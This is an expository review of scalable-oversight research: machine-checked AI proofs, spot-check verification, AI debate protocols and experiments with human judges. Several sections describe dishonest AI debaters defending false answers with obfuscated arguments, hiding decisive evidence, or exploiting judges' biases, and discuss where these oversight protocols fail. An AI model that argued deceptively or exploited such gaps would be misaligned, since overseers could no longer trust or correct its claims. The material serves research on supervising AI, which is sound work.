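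This isn't a very strong reason to doubt the result. Nobody has to take Alpöge's word for it, because Sutherland's page gives instructions for repeating the check, which takes less than four minutes on a computer with 64 processing threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Whoever repeats it must still trust the software and hardware, but anyone can inspect the software. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already take a great deal on trust when they use results from outside their specialism.

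The mathematician David Bessis raises a different objection, which would hold even if every checker were perfect. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, written months before Alpöge's release, he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. He argued that mathematicians used to value the solution of a hard problem because it nearly always required new concepts that other people could then use. A machine-generated proof without such concepts would establish the theorem but lack most of what made a solution valuable.

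Bessis's example is a 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's work on how densely spheres can fit together in 8 and 24 dimensions. The company Math Inc produced it with AI. Mathlib's maintainers couldn't add the code to their library as it was, because it didn't present its definitions and intermediate results in a form other people could build on. Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into a part that people understand and a part that they only know is correct, which he calls "Mathslop".

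This complaint also applies to practical decisions. Suppose an engineer can approve a bridge design because a machine-checked proof shows that it will carry a certain load. If the supplier then changes the steel, the engineer doesn't know which parts of the proof depended on the old steel and has to ask the machine for a new one. An engineer who understood the proof might see at once that the change affects only two joints.

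### Attempts to write a readable account

It is too early to say that nobody can understand Alpöge's proof, because people started trying to explain it almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reduces it to three steps. Simplified further, they are:

1. A certain sum over the primes stays below a ceiling throughout some very long stretches of numbers.
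2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none.
3. Zeta has a symmetry that rules out zeros to the left of the line as well.

This outline is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the ceiling holds, which is the hard part. The Lean proof establishes the ceiling with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and the chain's length is roughly the square root of the numbers involved. For numbers around a million, the chain has about a thousand links.

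Longer accounts have the same gap. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a working guide written with three AI systems. It grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling and two other estimates. It proves those two estimates but only reduces the ceiling to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter derivation published on 2 December, also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Twelve days after the release, a mathematician could therefore follow the argument from the ceiling to the Riemann hypothesis, but still had to rely on the Lean code for the ceiling itself.

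Progress on length has been faster. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein reports that it passed the same kinds of check. This fits with *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, in which Letovsky (2026), who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how programmers understand code, suggested two days later that an opaque proof may have an equivalent that is much easier to understand. One way to look for it is to compress the proof by replacing repeated patterns with named concepts and using concepts that readers already know.

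But length can't be the only thing that matters. Sernau also posted a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Letovsky allows that there may be criteria besides size. A reader who already knows the subject may prefer the compact version, but everyone else needs the steps it omits.

A readable account may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI had published both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two don't correspond. Someone who trusted the written proof because Lean had accepted "the proof" would have been relying on an argument that Lean had never checked. Anyone who explains Alpöge's proof in ordinary language will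 have to show that the explanation matches the code.

### What chess players could learn

Chess provides more direct evidence that people can learn ideas from a machine that plays better than they do. In an experiment by Schut and colleagues, four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move 24% of the time on average before studying its solutions and about 47% of the time afterwards.

The result is evidence against the view that superhuman reasoning is always beyond people. Yampolskiy claimed only that some of it is, and the experiment can't settle that claim because Schut and colleagues had discarded any concept that another AI system couldn't learn. The players therefore saw only concepts already known to be teachable, and they still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the later puzzles. Learning to pick the machine's move is also easier than learning to explain why it is right, and someone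 approving a decision would often need to be able to explain it.

### Checking parts without following the whole

Instead of understanding an entire argument or handing it to a computer, a person can check selected parts of it. Zhang and colleagues call this *verifiability without transparency*, meaning that a person can decide whether to accept a claim by checking its consequences or parts of the supporting argument, without seeing inside the AI system or knowing how it reached the claim. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a limited verifier questions an all-powerful prover. Zhang and colleagues replace the classical theory's verifier, a program that makes no errors, with a person who makes mistakes.

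The reviewer keeps a score, which starts at 1. When the claim passes a check, the reviewer divides the score by

*r = 1 − c × (1 − q)*

Here *q* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass the check if the reviewer did it correctly, and *c* is the lowest chance that the reviewer does it correctly. So *r* is the highest chance that a false claim would pass in practice. Passing a check raises the score more when a false claim would be less likely to pass it. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails. To limit the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, the reviewer accepts once the score reaches 20 (1/0.05).

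Zhang and colleagues prove that this limit on the risk holds however the AI system adapts its answers. But a careful reviewer can still reject true claims by mistake. The table applies their formulas to a reviewer who gets 98% of checks right and an AI system that always gives adequate answers when its claim is true.

| Chance that one check exposes a false claim | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
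|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 55% |
| 1 in 50 | 152 | 5% |

The method is useful with strong checks and nearly useless with weak ones. In the bottom row, the reviewer needs so many checks that a mistake somewhere is almost certain. If the claim had only 50 parts, checking them all would be quicker.

Some problems allow strong checks of a kind that few ordinary arguments do. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a proposed answer, a reviewer can multiply it by a random column of zeros and ones, then multiply the same column by the second original matrix and the result by the first, and see whether the two results match. This takes about three million multiplications and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. The proof checker Lean is stronger because it checks every step of a formal proof.

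The reviewer can choose some checks themselves, as long as they also keep making random checks with a probability fixed in advance and count only that random part when working out *q*. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule might want to ask about a speaker's two sessions because they look close together. If half the checks are random, each one counts for about half as much. A request for clarification doesn't change the score, so the system can't gain acceptance just by giving a fluent answer.

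### Decisions without a formal statement

All these guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues exclude all other claims from their model. A diagnosis usually meets that condition, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. But no one can prove a diagnosis from the symptoms, whatever axioms they start with. The evidence only makes it more or less likely, and Lean can't check whether a doctor has weighed that evidence sensibly.

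Machines can still check parts of a medical decision. Suppose an AI system recommends a blood thinner for an elderly woman who has an irregular heartbeat and has fallen before. Ordinary software can check the dose against her kidney function, look for interactions with her other medicines and recalculate her stroke risk from a standard formula. These checks are useful because a tired doctor might get any of them wrong. But they can't determine whether bleeding from another fall is a greater danger to her than a stroke. To judge that, the doctor needs reasons she can weigh against what she knows about the patient. A hospital can also compare the system's past recommendations with what happened to patients, but it would then be trusting the system's track record rather than judging its reasoning.

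For a policy, the first difficulty is often saying what a right answer would be. People can always write down a formal goal, and a machine may be able to prove that a plan achieves it. Suppose a hospital asks for the order of treatment that gives the shortest average wait. One doctor has three patients with sprained ankles, who need ten minutes each, and one with a heart attack, who needs an hour. The order that meets the goal treats the heart attack last.

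| Order of treatment | Waits in minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ankles first | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 |
| Heart attack first | 0, 60, 70, 80 | 52.5 |

The machine can prove that treating the ankles first is best, and Lean would accept the proof. The mistake is in the goal, which left out urgency. Anyone can see this with four patients, but in a plan for a national health service the same mistake could be hidden among thousands of rules. A second system might help by pointing out a case like the patient with the heart attack.

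Mathematicians had agreed for generations on what the Riemann hypothesis was, so they could read the statement without the argument. People seldom agree that precisely about what they want from a policy, and they often find out by looking at the reasons for a proposal. A hospital manager who read that the ankles should go first because they are quicker to treat would realise that speed was the wrong goal, but might approve the same plan after seeing only that it was "proved optimal".

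## Can sound reasoning always be broken into steps a person can judge?

The hospital manager could judge the treatment plan because the reason for it fitted into one sentence. Advocates of debate want to break a longer reason into a tree of such sentences. Two AI systems would then explore the tree until they reached a sentence the judge could assess. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano write that they had hoped this would work for a tree of any size, provided a person could understand each step. They changed their minds after their 2020 experiments, in which people debated physics problems.

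### An error that neither side can find

By then the debaters had to discuss one disputed claim at a time, and cross-examination made it harder for them to shift the meanings of words. But a dishonest debater could still defend a wrong answer with a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. The honest debater knew the answer was wrong but couldn't find the error, and the dishonest one didn't know where it was either. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they studied allowed an argument like this.

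The honest debater facing such an *obfuscated argument* can only say that each step is probably right and that at least one must be wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes they never published. A computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use 3 or 5.

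The honest debater runs a stronger test of this kind on RSA-2048 and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says the number has no factors, splits the range where they could lie into parts, and claims that no part contains one. At least one of those claims is false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor. A widely used form of encryption depends on how hard that is.

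| | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Its defender says | Every step is right | Every step is right |
| The opponent says | Some step is wrong, but I can't tell which | Some step is wrong, but I can't tell which |
| A judge who checks one step finds | It is right | It is almost certainly right |

If the dishonest debater divides the range into a million parts, at most two of them contain a factor. A judge who checks a thousand parts at random then has about a 0.2% chance of finding a false claim.

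Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could point out that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so an opponent who can't find one probably has no case. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference, because both the honest and the dishonest ones were long and an error in any of many steps could ruin either. Asking whether a debater really reached the answer by the argument given doesn't help either, because honest debaters have to replace their own shortcuts with steps the judge can follow.

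The experiments show that the problem can arise in ordinary language as well as in number theory, but not how common it is, because Barnes and Christiano don't report how often judges were fooled and didn't systematically ask other experts to look for the errors.

### What an expert can know but not write down

Suppose an engineer who has worked with pumps for thirty years hears one running and is 90% sure that a bearing is about to fail. Her confidence may be justified even if she can't write out an argument that would make a layperson equally sure, with every step open to checking. Barnes and Christiano think experts are very often in this position, and that this is the underlying reason for obfuscated arguments.

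The engineer's reasoning is short because it uses concepts the layperson lacks, and she trusts those concepts because they have worked before. Without them, the argument gets much longer. If it takes 30 necessary steps and the layperson is 99% sure of each, the argument has only a 74% chance of being right, assuming the errors are independent. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the layperson would have to be about 99.65% sure of every step.

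The honest physics arguments were similarly demanding. Barnes and Christiano mapped out two of them, and each already had around 30 steps with less than half the argument written down. To decide for the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of the final claim, a requirement they call "probably unreasonable".

They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have neither kind of argument. In the complexity analogy, limiting the debaters to realistic computing power shrinks what a judge can supervise from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one side must be able to write out the whole proof.

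### Writing out every step

The most direct reply is to accept that restriction and see how much is possible within it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, so someone needs to check every passage, but paying experts to read every draft in full would make training far too expensive.

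In their protocol, Alice writes out her complete reasoning in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step he says is wrong, which a person then judges. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the contract is. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

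Obfuscation can't occur here because the proof assumes that both debaters can predict what a person would say about any single step. Bob can therefore check the reasoning line by line and find any error. When people would disagree about a step, Alice predicts how likely they are to accept it. If Bob challenges her prediction, the judge asks for several opinions.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) illustrates Bob's role with a historical example. Robert Moses, a New York official who never held elected office, drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without realising this. The paper suggests involving a rival drafter who knows the law as well as Moses did.

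This is a strong guarantee for any reasoning that Alice can write out in full. But the contract must come with an explanation of every clause, detailed enough to answer any objection Bob might raise. After training, no person judges the steps, and users accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When the full argument is too long to write

Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that all of an AI system's reasoning has a human-checkable version. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held hypothesis in computer science that an ordinary computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so the human-checkable version exists, and its length is at most some power of the length of the original.

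That power can still make the argument too long to write down, even for the AI system. If 10,000 steps of the system's own reasoning become 10,000³ human-sized steps, the argument has a trillion steps. A rule of thumb learned in training has the same problem, since its full justification might be as long as the training data.

One remedy is to expand only the part under dispute. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one would take 1,000 steps small enough for a person to judge. Writing out everything would take a million steps. Instead, Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, Alice expands it into another 1,000, and Bob picks one of those for the judge, so Alice writes only 2,000 steps in total.

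This brings obfuscation back, because some of Alice's 1,000 steps may be claims that neither system can assess. If one is false and Bob can't tell which, he needs all of them expanded, which makes the argument a million steps long again.

Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes he chose himself, so that he knows the factors, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has factors in a certain range. If the copy gets it wrong, Alice has been claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

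The test works only if Bob can make up a question that looks like the real ones and has an answer he already knows. He can do this with products of primes, but not when the puzzle is to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output, because he can't plant an answer without solving the puzzle. Alice's copy could also say "I don't know", which would count against her only if Bob could show that his question was about as hard as hers. Brown-Cohen and Irving didn't find a way to make the protocol work.

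### Putting probabilities on the parts

The protocol that came next doesn't require Bob to find the error. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it in four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
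4. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and she earns more when his error is larger. Bob also loses points if his estimates are inconsistent, for example if he calls a claim unlikely but gives its parts probabilities that would make it likely.

Suppose Alice claims that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor, when exactly one does. Bob doesn't know which one, so he says that each range is 99.9% likely to be empty but that they can't all be empty. Whichever range Alice picks is almost certainly empty, and Bob's estimate for it is then off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument.

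But suppose Alice has a sound argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Bob can again say that each step is 99.9% likely to be right and that one of them must be wrong. Alice can't show that he is off by more than 0.1% on any step, so she earns almost nothing for a correct argument too. To prevent this, the protocol requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors about the parts can't greatly change the whole.

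*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* measures stability with *ρ*, the number that Li and colleagues later used for sensitivity. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most *ρ* × *ε*, even if the errors tend to occur together. The table applies this to a claim with nine sound pieces of evidence, each with a 5% chance of being misjudged.

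| The claim needs | Misjudgments that would overturn it | *ρ* | Greatest chance of a wrong conclusion | *ρ*⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1 | 9 | 45% | 59,049 |
| At least seven | 3 | 3 | 15% | 243 |
| At least five | 5 | 1.8 | 9% | 19 |

The last column matters when each piece of evidence rests on nine more, and so on for five levels. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ*⁵. If the claim needs all nine pieces at every level, that number equals the number of claims at the bottom of the tree, so the protocol saves nothing. If it needs only five of the nine, training needs far fewer debates.

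The guarantee is that an honest Alice can secure a minimum score against any Bob if her argument is stable and she knows the answer to every part of it. If she is dishonest, there is a Bob who keeps her score low on average, even when her argument is unstable and full of questions nobody can answer. An unstable argument therefore leads the judge to reject a right answer, which is safer than accepting a wrong one but gives up some of the system's knowledge.

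The proof shows that this Bob needs an amount of computation comparable to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts at each level. That factor is 512 with three parts and about 134 million with nine, so arguments have to branch into only a few parts at a time. The proof also shows that a good Bob exists without giving a way to train one, because its procedure for constructing Bob uses the true answers at every step, and nobody could run it.

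The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability by how likely each part was given the others, while the July 2026 version uses how likely each part is on its own. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Whether the title promised too much

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but called the paper's title "a bit misleading", because the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano described in 2020. She expected a new title in the next version, but the revised paper still has the old one.

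Her reason is that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had raised was how to accept honest arguments that look just like dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects all unstable arguments doesn't solve that problem. She also pointed out that a stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can build up, such as a proof that depends on every step.

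Barnes is right about the title, although the claim in the abstract is only to "mitigate" the problem. Her point about proofs needs a small qualification, because the corrected definition allows errors to build up, but the debate requires more computation as they do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could give mathematical claims to a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

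For claims of the second sort, Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. If three independent tests are each right 90% of the time, a majority of them is right 97.2% of the time. But if all three read the same faulty instrument, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and a judge may not be able to tell from the debate that they share it. They leave open whether people can recognise independent evidence and how often real questions have enough of it.

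Others in the discussion asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, or if people are biased in a way she can exploit. Irving conceded that the guarantee fails if Alice is the stronger model, because it assumes she and Bob have the same knowledge and methods. He also accepted that a systematic human bias could defeat the protocol, and called this "a big issue".

Barnes sees possible ways around the problem. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most questions, and the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on separate lines of evidence. A future protocol might also detect whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. A mathematician can often see quickly that a proposed lemma is false, so a proof about a primality test is easier to trust than a list of empty ranges.

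### Where the judge should look

Research in 2026 suggests that the amount of human effort is not the difficult part of the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read, also proved that the judge must read at least about 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input. Picking the bits at random could reduce this minimum to 17 at best. But Bob still has to find the error for the judge, and nobody knows whether the numbers stay this small when his computing power is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues haven't tried the method with real language models.

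In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which is telling the truth, and that this may be unrealistic. Their method uses one system instead of two, and a person makes spot checks. It works when the conclusion would still hold if a small share of judgments were wrong.

Suppose a review of a contract involves 10,000 human judgments, and its conclusion holds unless more than 5% of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 500 of the judgments the system reports must be wrong. A person who checks 60 at random will find at least one error about 95% of the time. The system could also cheat by asking the wrong questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the system commit to a compact summary of its questions and answers before the checks begin.

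Everyone has to agree on the exact review procedure in advance, which suits a checklist better than an open-ended investigation. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method with a single system can work for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the person has to check them all.

Li and colleagues also include Bob but require less of him. Their rules let him object to oversensitive arguments, so he needs to understand how an argument fits together but doesn't have to know which part is false. Suppose doctors agree to diagnose a certain disease if a scan is positive and at least two of three blood tests are abnormal. Alice says that all four findings are present. One mistake about the scan would overturn her diagnosis, but it would take two mistakes about the blood tests to do the same.

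| Finding | How often Bob checks it |
|---|---|
| Scan | 40% |
| Blood test 1 | 20% |
| Blood test 2 | 20% |
| Blood test 3 | 20% |

If the diagnosis is wrong, either the scan is negative or at least two blood tests are normal, so Bob has at least a 40% chance of picking a false finding. If he checked all four findings equally often, he would have a 25% chance of catching a mistake about the scan. Repeating the debate five times, with a fresh choice each time, raises his minimum chance of picking a false finding at least once from 40% to about 92%. Bob can do the same calculation for any rule that combines the parts into a conclusion.

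The limit that Li and colleagues proved for all such protocols holds only if researchers use nothing but people's verdicts. Some famous results about proofs avoid a similar limit by using the checker's program. Doing the same here would require writing down the rules by which people judge, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They think it more promising to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, but they have no protocol that does this.

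The condition Barnes and Christiano proposed in 2020 has held up well. There are now protocols, backed by proofs, for arguments that are short or whose conclusions can survive some errors in their parts. But no known protocol lets a person evaluate, with reasonable effort, a long chain of uncertain judgments that must all be right. On present knowledge, sound reasoning can't always be broken into few enough steps for a person to judge.

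### Learning what the judge accepts

All these results assume that the debaters know how the judge will rule. Lechner and colleagues think this leaves out the most important part. They believe that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned about the world than from computing power, and that the system must also learn what the judge considers a good argument.

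They show how that can go wrong with a judge who hears the same question repeatedly and understands only one of two kinds of evidence. If Alice presents the kind the judge understands, the judge gives the right answer. If she presents the other kind, the judge sides with Bob. Suppose Alice starts with a wrong answer and evidence the judge doesn't understand, and Bob agrees with her. The judge accepts her answer, so she has no reason to change it and keeps winning with it indefinitely.

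Alice has a one in four chance of starting this way if she chooses at random. A common way of scoring debaters gives Bob no reason to object, even though agreeing with her might seem foolish. It rates his strategy by how he would do against the best possible Alice, who would beat him every time whatever he said. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided. His best strategy is then to contradict Alice every time, and in this example she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before she learns the right answer.

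The new score doesn't always help. In the example where only cooperating debaters learn the right answers, opponents who use the score can still be wrong half the time. So opponents may not learn to give an argument even when it has short, clear steps.

### Decisions on which to test the conditions

To learn how much real reasoning meets these conditions, researchers need a class of real decisions where they can measure them, not just more theory. Irving said in the discussion with Barnes that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like to see well-trained judges spend a long time on each case. She would test whether they reach the right answer with very high reliability, which is a stricter standard than beating a comparison group.

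Reviews of medical treatments would be a good place to start. Doctors have often had to decide about a treatment from small trials, years before a large trial gave a clearer answer. Researchers could give an AI system only the trials available at the time and ask it to defend a recommendation in steps that a doctor from another specialty could check. They would count the steps and ask the system about each one separately to see whether it could answer correctly.

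The researchers could estimate stability by asking other doctors to judge the same trials. If 5% of the verdicts on individual trials changed, and this reversed the conclusion in 10% of the reviews, then ordinary errors would change conclusions at twice the rate they changed verdicts. An adversary could choose more damaging errors, so the true *ρ* would be at least 2. The researchers would also need to check whether trials that seemed independent shared patients, authors or data.

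They could then plant one false claim in some of the reviews and ask a second system of equal ability which branch contained it. If the second system usually identified the right branch, obfuscation would be a minor problem in this field, even where the arguments were unstable. If it did no better than chance, the judge could rely only on the stable arguments.

Changes to computer programs would make a useful comparison, because bugs found later show which changes were faulty, and each test of the code adds some independent evidence. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, suggested a harder case in the same discussion. Two debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, but the judge can't, and they argue about whether the proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author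 would naturally choose. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

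## Do people judge better when AI systems argue in front of them?

In Pfau's example, the debaters have read the textbook and the judge hasn't. The best-known experiments with human judges gave the debaters the same advantage, which probably accounts for much of their success. When researchers removed that advantage, people still gained from reading a debate, but more than two in five chose the wrong answer afterwards. In all these experiments the judge picks one of two answers, so guessing is right half the time.

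### Early experiments with short stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple kind of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They took hard questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words and paid writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each writer had 500 characters and could add up to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. They saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments.

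The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the extracts but no arguments. So knowing where to look in the story helped, and the arguments added nothing. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of them said they distrusted the arguments, which seems reasonable because half of the arguments defended a wrong answer.

The arguments might have failed to help because the writers had not seen the opposing argument and so could not reply to it. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 of the better judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and extracts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference small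 enough to be due to chance.

These results are mostly of historical interest now, because people wrote the arguments, the exchanges were very short, and the judges could skim the story themselves.

### Debaters who hold a text the judge can't see

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns arguing and judging. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended opposite answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and any short quotations they chose, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and end the debate at any point, but lost a few points for each extra round.

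A judge who does well in this setting may just be learning from people who know the story. Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison called *consultancy* to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, the judge talks to a single adviser. The researchers assign the adviser an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. The adviser can write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the amount of text per round the same.

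*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with AI debaters, and also recorded how often judges were right when shown only the question and the two answers.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | – |
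| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate had no advantage in the second row, apparently because GPT-4 argued poorly in both roles. As a debater, it quoted less than people did and often repeated the same quotations. As an adviser, it was unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. Human advisers defending the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

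Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI systems were, for instance by having a model write 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. This is encouraging for debate, although picking the best of several finished arguments optimizes for persuasiveness much less strongly than training debaters with reinforcement learning.

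### Why the hidden text matters

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges reached better verdicts when two people debated than when one person advised them alone, even though they saw less of the story on average (3.5% versus 5.8%). A dishonest adviser can leave out the passage that settles the question, and in 52% of the wrong verdicts with a single human adviser, the judge never managed to extract that key evidence. In a debate, the other side has every reason to quote it.

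But debate is unusually well suited to cases where the judge can't see the text. The story usually contains a passage that favours the right answer, which the honest debater can quote and the judge can trust. The quotation plays the same part as the revealed pixel in the game with the cat and the dog. The loan officer in the electrician's case, by contrast, can already read the whole file. A second system can point to a line the officer overlooked, but it has no hidden text to reveal. The officer's difficulty is deciding what the file means, such as whether a fall in income is temporary.

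Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their debaters knew more than the judge but didn't reason better, whereas debate is meant to work with AI systems that do both. They also note that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies a more capable system would find.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on COVID-19, a subject that people have strong feelings about, as they rarely do about a science-fiction story they haven't read. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. OpenAI's GPT-4o either argued both sides for three rounds or acted as a single adviser, and the judges could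 ask it questions. It had scientific sources to cite, so the debaters again had information the judges didn't.

| Judges' views | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, where it could be due to chance. Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. The leads differ because the single adviser made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges slightly better.

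Judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for a falsehood. The average is 60% only because the researchers gave the adviser the wrong side about half the time, so the conclusion depends heavily on which of these figures is used for comparison.

An ordinary AI assistant gives the answer it thinks is right, and on many questions it is right far more often than that. If judges had reacted to each argument in the same way, they would have done as well with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time as they did with the debate. But they would probably trust an adviser with a good record more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

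As Michael and colleagues intended, consultancy therefore tests the worst case, in which an adviser is as likely to mislead as to inform. Beating consultancy is a reason to prefer debate when nobody can tell whether a system is trying to be honest, but it isn't evidence that two arguing systems are better than one good assistant.

### Debate without a hidden text

The most informative study so far, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), reported five experiments with 507 people, none of them specialists in the topics. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since surpassed by newer ones. The study also removed the hidden text, so the debaters had only what the model had learned in training.

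The questions concerned ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one question, the participant had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the true answer) or paid for research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable. In the debate, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't really work.

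Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for instance whether reliable supersonic aircraft exist. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false belief, discarding some responses at random where necessary. Each participant then answered the specific question, read a debate or talked to a single adviser, and answered again. Some people who read a debate got a different question about the same topic at the end, to test whether what they had learned carried over.

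| What people did | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Talked to a single adviser | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant, and it was modest. People who had read the debate were still wrong 39 times out of 92 on a question with two possible answers. Guessing by coin toss would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

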